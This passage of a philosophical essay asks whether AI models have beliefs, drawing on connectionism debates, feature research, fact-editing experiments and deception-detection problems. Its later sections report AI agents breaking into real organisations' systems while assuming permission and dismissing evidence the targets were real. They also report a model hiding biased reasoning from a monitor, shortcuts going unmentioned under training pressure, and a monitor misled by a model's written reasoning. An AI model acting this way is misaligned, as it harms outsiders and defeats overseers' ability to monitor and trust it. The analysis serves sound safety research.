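Some critics suggested that the beliefs in the 1990 network were the patterns of activation in its hidden units, since each sentence produced its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they aren't thinking about it. Egan answered that lasting beliefs and current thoughts don't need the same explanation. Representationalists already need two explanations, one for explicit beliefs and one for implicit ones.

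Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden way that such networks store propositions separately. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel offered a small distributed network as a counterexample. One reply was that the network's separately acting parts aren't truly distributed. Larger networks now provide much better evidence.

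### Overlapping patterns that act separately

A simple calculation shows how states can share units and still act separately. Suppose that a layer has only two units but represents three features, each by a direction in its activations:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can measure a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A layer that treats negative numbers as zero will respond only to the first feature, so it is clear which feature acted, even though the first unit helps to represent all three. This method fails if too many features are present together. With all three, the activations cancel out to (0, 0) and no feature has any effect.

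Sparse autoencoders find directions like these in language models, where few features are active at once. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shares its units with many other features, but researchers could still amplify it alone. This is strong evidence against the second step of the 1990 argument, at least as a general claim about distributed networks.

Finding such features is weaker evidence for beliefs, because a feature for a bridge is not yet a belief that the bridge is in San Francisco, and how finely the features divide depends partly on the researchers' method. The representation of Texas that Claude used to get from "Dallas" to "Austin" is closer to what folk psychology requires. If Clouseau's brain were as easy to inspect, we could look for representations of the train and the hotel in the same way.

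### Editing one fact at a time

Features show what a model is representing at the moment. To find out whether it also stores facts separately from one another, researchers try to change them one at a time. They first replace or disable activations in different layers to see which layers most affect the model's answer, then change some of the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this approach to edit GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their later method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once.

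*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists the usual tests of an edit. Only the targeted fact should change, the new fact should hold in other wordings and contexts, the edit should affect few weights, and the model should otherwise work as well as before. If Egan is right, the number of weights affected matters for engineering but not for belief. The other tests roughly match what we would expect if Henry forgot one thing.

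However, even Henry can't lose just one belief. As Egan points out, if he forgets that the keys are in the refrigerator, he also stops believing some things that follow from it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) similarly says that if an edit moves a footballer to another team, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the player's nationality should not. An edit that changed one sentence and nothing else would be too isolated to be a change of belief.

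Edits often change both too little and too much. They may change an answer without changing the conclusions that depend on it, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) calls superficial editing. They also disturb unrelated facts. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, using five editing methods. They measured how similar the model's activations were for the two facts, then edited one and recorded how much the output for the other changed. The rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

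So facts with overlapping activations are harder to change separately. But the correlation doesn't show how much harm the edits did, since a small change in an answer's probability may not change the answer. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations. Repeated editing does more damage. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), successive batches of MEMIT edits gradually change unrelated behaviour and can end in catastrophic forgetting.

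Some edits may not remove the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited three small models to say, for example, that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. For each model and editing method, they trained a single *mask*, which sets a fixed selection of the edited weights to zero. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. On edits not used to train the mask, the model preferred the original answer again 68% to 82% of the time. The mask was the same for every fact, so it can't have supplied those answers, and they must have survived the edit.

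Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress facts without overwriting them. The edited layer's signal is so strong that later layers attend to it and make little use of the original information. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Suppression explains why conclusions that depend on the old fact often stay the same. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the one place where the model stores the fact.

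*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) compared editing the component of a network that stored facts with replacing it. The component held 16,384 invented facts about who wrote which book. To change 10% of them, the researchers built a new component and swapped it in, and the result scored above 0.98 out of 1. The best method of editing the old component scored 0.847. In this artificial case, the facts as a group were easier to separate from the rest of the network than from one another.

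These failures don't show that models store nothing separately, because a clumsy edit can damage even things that are stored separately. Slocum and colleagues had more success training models on many documents about a false claim, which suggests that the editing methods caused some of the failures. The evidence is also narrow. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most of this research covers simple facts that link a subject to an object, such as Rome to Italy. Such research tells us little about beliefs like the belief that most museums would close without public money.

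The experiments refute the claim that beliefs that share storage can't be separate causes, but they don't fully establish propositional modularity. Language models have something like beliefs about simple facts, which researchers can partly separate from the rest. Whether this is also true of more complicated beliefs is an open question. The experiments don't show how human memory works, but they remove a reason for thinking that a brain with distributed storage would have no beliefs.

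### Revising the concept or replacing it

If folk psychology turned out to be wrong about how people and models store what they know, Lycan would still say that beliefs exist and that people had been mistaken about what they are like. Ramsey and colleagues objected that, by this standard, phlogiston exists too and is really oxygen. Stich later came to think that neither side was right, arguing that our ordinary judgements about what words refer to give no definite answer when the theory behind a word is seriously false. If so, "There are no beliefs" may be neither true nor false, and we would do better to ask which of the predictions we make with the word "belief" fail.

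A more modest proposal is to stop using "belief" as a scientific category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that weeds exist, but "weed" is no use to botanists because it groups together unrelated plants that people don't want. Paul Griffiths made a similar case against "emotion", arguing that fear and jealousy probably come from very different mechanisms. In a language model, "belief" may likewise cover both facts stored in the weights and judgements that last for one conversation. Researchers may need separate terms for these, because a user's correction can change the judgement without changing the stored fact.

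More precise terms can also allow better predictions. For the edited GPT-J, "a one-way link from the Eiffel Tower to Rome" predicts the model's behavior better than "a belief that the tower is in Rome", because the edit didn't link Rome back to the tower.

But a one-way link can't always replace a belief. We can't use it to predict what the model will recommend to a tourist who wants to see the tower and hates flying. That requires a state that combines with goals and other information. We also need to be able to call that state wrong to explain why the tourist ends up in the wrong city. Chalmers defines "quasi-belief" in terms of behaviour, which allows for all of this, but he deliberately leaves out what inside the system produces the behaviour.

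A successor concept would also have to apply to systems that work differently inside. If a user tells two different assistants that the budget file is now in Archive, both should look there, even if they have no weights or features in common. An explanation in terms of one assistant's features wouldn't explain what the other does. Ramsey and colleagues found nothing in common between the weights of their two networks, and took this as a reason to give up the concept of belief. It seems at least as good a reason to keep a concept that doesn't depend on the weights.

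## What depends on whether the ascription is literal

A user who only wants to know where an assistant will look for a file can ignore most disputes about belief. If "it thinks the file is in Archive" correctly predicts that the assistant will search Archive, the user doesn't need to know whether the sentence is literally true. Other uses of such sentences require more than a correct prediction.

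| What someone wants to do | What they need |
|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in familiar situations | A description that has worked in similar situations |
| Predict behaviour in new situations | A stable cause inside the system that will still operate there |
| Detect deception | A stable cause, and a way to tell what the system believes apart from what it says |
| Blame the system itself | Literal beliefs and intentions, and probably an ability to understand reasons |
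| Judge whether things are going well for it | Literal desires or conscious feelings, depending on what welfare is |

A programmer who notices that an assistant "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another can correct this in the prompt and get better code, whichever theory of belief is true. But a company deciding whether to let the assistant make payments unsupervised has no record of similar cases, so it needs some reason to expect the assistant's past behaviour to continue. An inner state that guides many different actions would provide one, even if a sceptic refused to call it a belief.

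Whether blame requires literal beliefs or intentions depends on whom we are blaming. The owner of a dog that bites someone can be responsible whatever the dog believed, and a developer can be responsible for damage done by a model that believes nothing. But we can't say that the model itself meant to do harm unless it literally has intentions. Even having intentions may not be enough for blame, since toddlers have them and we don't generally blame toddlers for the harm they do.

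Whether literal desires matter for an AI system's welfare depends on what makes a life go well. If it is getting what one wants, the system must literally want things. We can predict a chess program's moves by saying that it wants to win, but that doesn't make winning good for it. If only feelings matter, a system with literal desires must also be conscious to have welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a welfare assessment as well as safety tests, so at least one developer already treats AI welfare as a practical question.

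### Error, reflex and deception

Suppose an assistant tells a visitor that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed. The statement is false because of what the words mean and when the museum opens. A recorded telephone message could be false in the same way without believing anything.

The statement is an *error* if the assistant has the hours wrong, perhaps because it read an old leaflet. An error requires a belief, or at least a state that misrepresents the hours, but not an intention to mislead.

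A *reflex that misleads* gives others false beliefs, but the system doesn't act because of that effect. For example, an opossum plays dead when threatened. The assistant's training may have rewarded cheerful replies, so it now says yes to any hopeful question. Only the visitor needs to have beliefs for this to happen.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The assistant would be doing this if it said that the museum was open so that the visitor would believe it and buy a Monday ticket. Strategic deception requires the assistant to have a goal, a belief about how the visitor will react, and normally a belief that the museum is closed. The assistant could also mislead the visitor without saying anything false, by remarking that many people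 enjoy museums on Mondays.

We can often distinguish a reflex from a strategy by changing what the audience believes. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, we could tell the assistant that the visitor has already read the current opening hours. If the assistant was following a strategy, it should now try something else instead of giving the same cheerful yes that a reflex would produce.

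### Why clear examples are hard to find

Developers want a detector, such as a probe, that warns them when a model is deceiving someone. To test it, they need examples that are definitely strategic deception and others that are definitely honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. It adopts the intentional stance, so the difficulty doesn't come from an especially strict theory of belief.

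Some behaviour that looks strategic may just be habit. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities.

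Other examples may be role play. One test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the president whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and hidden nerves, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked it who would write such a prompt, it very often said an AI safety researcher. The test counts the assurance as dishonest, although Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone.

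In another test, a user said that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. The model Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Someone trying to deceive the user wouldn't have revealed that.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was an error rather than a lie, and a detector that did not flag it would be correct.

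Researchers could instead look for any statement the model believes to be false, a broader and more common category, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could train a false belief into a model and then get it to lie about that belief, but they would have to check that the training had worked, which would be hard if the model was good at hiding the belief.

Even with good examples, a detector that reads activations can only work if different deceptions have something in common inside the model. If someone stored all of a model's replies in a lookup table like Block's, some entries would be deceptive by any behavioural test, but nothing about how they were stored would distinguish them from the rest. So even someone who thinks belief doesn't require a stable inner cause needs there to be one in order to detect deception from the inside.

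### Models that were told they had no internet access

Agents provide better evidence than chatbots in one respect, because their actions can contradict what they say. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic initially said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

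In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now judged that models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

A model in this position might have believed that it was in a test, acted as if it was without believing it, or never represented the question at all. If we assume that it would rather not harm real outsiders, these explanations make different predictions:

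| Evidence | Believed it was a test | Acted as if it was | Did not represent the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers add signs that the systems are real | It stops once they convince it | It says that the systems may be real and continues | It continues without mentioning the question |
| Researchers ask it in private | It gives the same answer as in public | It may admit doubts that it had left out | It works out an answer on the spot, which may vary with the wording |
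| Researchers alter an inner state that tracks whether the systems are real | Its actions change | Its actions stay the same | They find no such state until someone asks |

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model clearly read the evidence that way after only about one in every hundred of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but this doesn't show that its stated belief was insincere. People who badly want something to be true also explain away evidence against it, and many of them do believe it.

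The company then replayed the exercise from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. When the company added signs that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without those signs. The replays suggest that the July explanation was wrong to claim that the model acted because it believed it was in a simulation, though it may still have believed this at the time.

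When the replay included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. It seems to have cared much more about harm that was certain than about a risk of harm. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

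The case for a genuine belief is stronger for an unreleased research model in another of the incidents. It ran many tests of whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed that last part and found that the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so stopping had been partly luck. But it never stopped if the company's name was fictional, and always stopped if the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

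Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed it had permission. Further signs that the target was real made almost no difference to how often it continued, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69% to 23%. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always admitted it had none. So it may have taken permission for granted without considering it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to not representing the question. It never described its surroundings as simulated or asked whether it had permission, and it raised the possibility that its targets were unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning steps. When the researchers asked, it always said that it was authorised, but it may have come up with that answer only because they asked. Or it may already have believed this implicitly, as most people believe that giraffes can't drive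 buses.

Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into English. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up. A more informative test would be to alter the state behind those descriptions and see whether the model's actions changed. Repeating the exercise in an actual simulation would be less informative, because a model that concluded it was in a simulation would be correct.

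"Believed it was a test" is also too vague, because a model may behave differently depending on what it thinks the test is for. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied cases where Gemini reasoned that a situation was contrived. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it thought the situation was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation. The team did not show that these interpretations caused the behaviour. But if a model cheats because it thinks cheating is the point of a puzzle, we learn less about how it would treat real people than if it cheats while believing the people are real.

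### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Much of this evidence comes from what models write before they act. Training can change what a model writes without a corresponding change in what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's reasoning affected its score, so mentioning a shortcut could lower that score. Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

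Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have found

1,000 × (1 − 0.112) = 888 at the start

1,260 × (1 − 0.364) ≈ 801 at the end

and would have thought that the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

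A model that doesn't mention a shortcut may be hiding it, or may be using it out of habit, without needing to think about it. A detector trained on labels taken from the model's written reasoning would classify both cases as honest. An explicit plan to deceive someone is much better evidence of deception than an omission, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that current models still struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning.

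A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the claim there that everything was simulated.

### The costs of ascribing too much or too little

Ascribing beliefs too readily can lead to misplaced trust. The monitor would have let a harmful series of actions pass because it took a statement for a sincere and well-founded belief. People may also read human motives into a model, such as a wish to survive when the model is continuing what it takes to be a story about blackmail. They might then try to remove a motive that isn't there and leave the real cause unaddressed.

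If people ascribe too few beliefs and desires to a model, they may not notice when it is acting strategically. Developers who dismiss a deception as a reflex might only train the model not to respond to one trigger. If the model has a goal, it could then find another way to achieve it. People could also ignore the model's interests if it has desires or feelings, possibly across millions of conversations.

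A single judgement can involve both mistakes. In July, Anthropic gave too much weight to a belief its models professed, and so gave too little weight to their willingness to risk harm. Someone can take a model's goals seriously without relying on what the model says they are.

People often have to act before they know whether an ascription is true. If p is the probability that it is, a precaution is worth taking when

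p > cost of a needless precaution / (cost of a needless precaution + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If missing a model's strategy would be 50 times as bad as a needless investigation, developers should investigate when the probability of a strategy is above 1/51, or about 2%. A 2% probability wouldn't justify telling the public that the model is a schemer, because a false accusation does different harm from a needless investigation. A small chance that a model has interests may justify modest measures on its behalf, but not every sacrifice.

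Some simple measures make sense whether or not the model wants anything. The research model began to look beyond its assigned target after that target had shut down. Anthropic replayed the exercise with a command that let the model give up without penalty if something had gone wrong. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.
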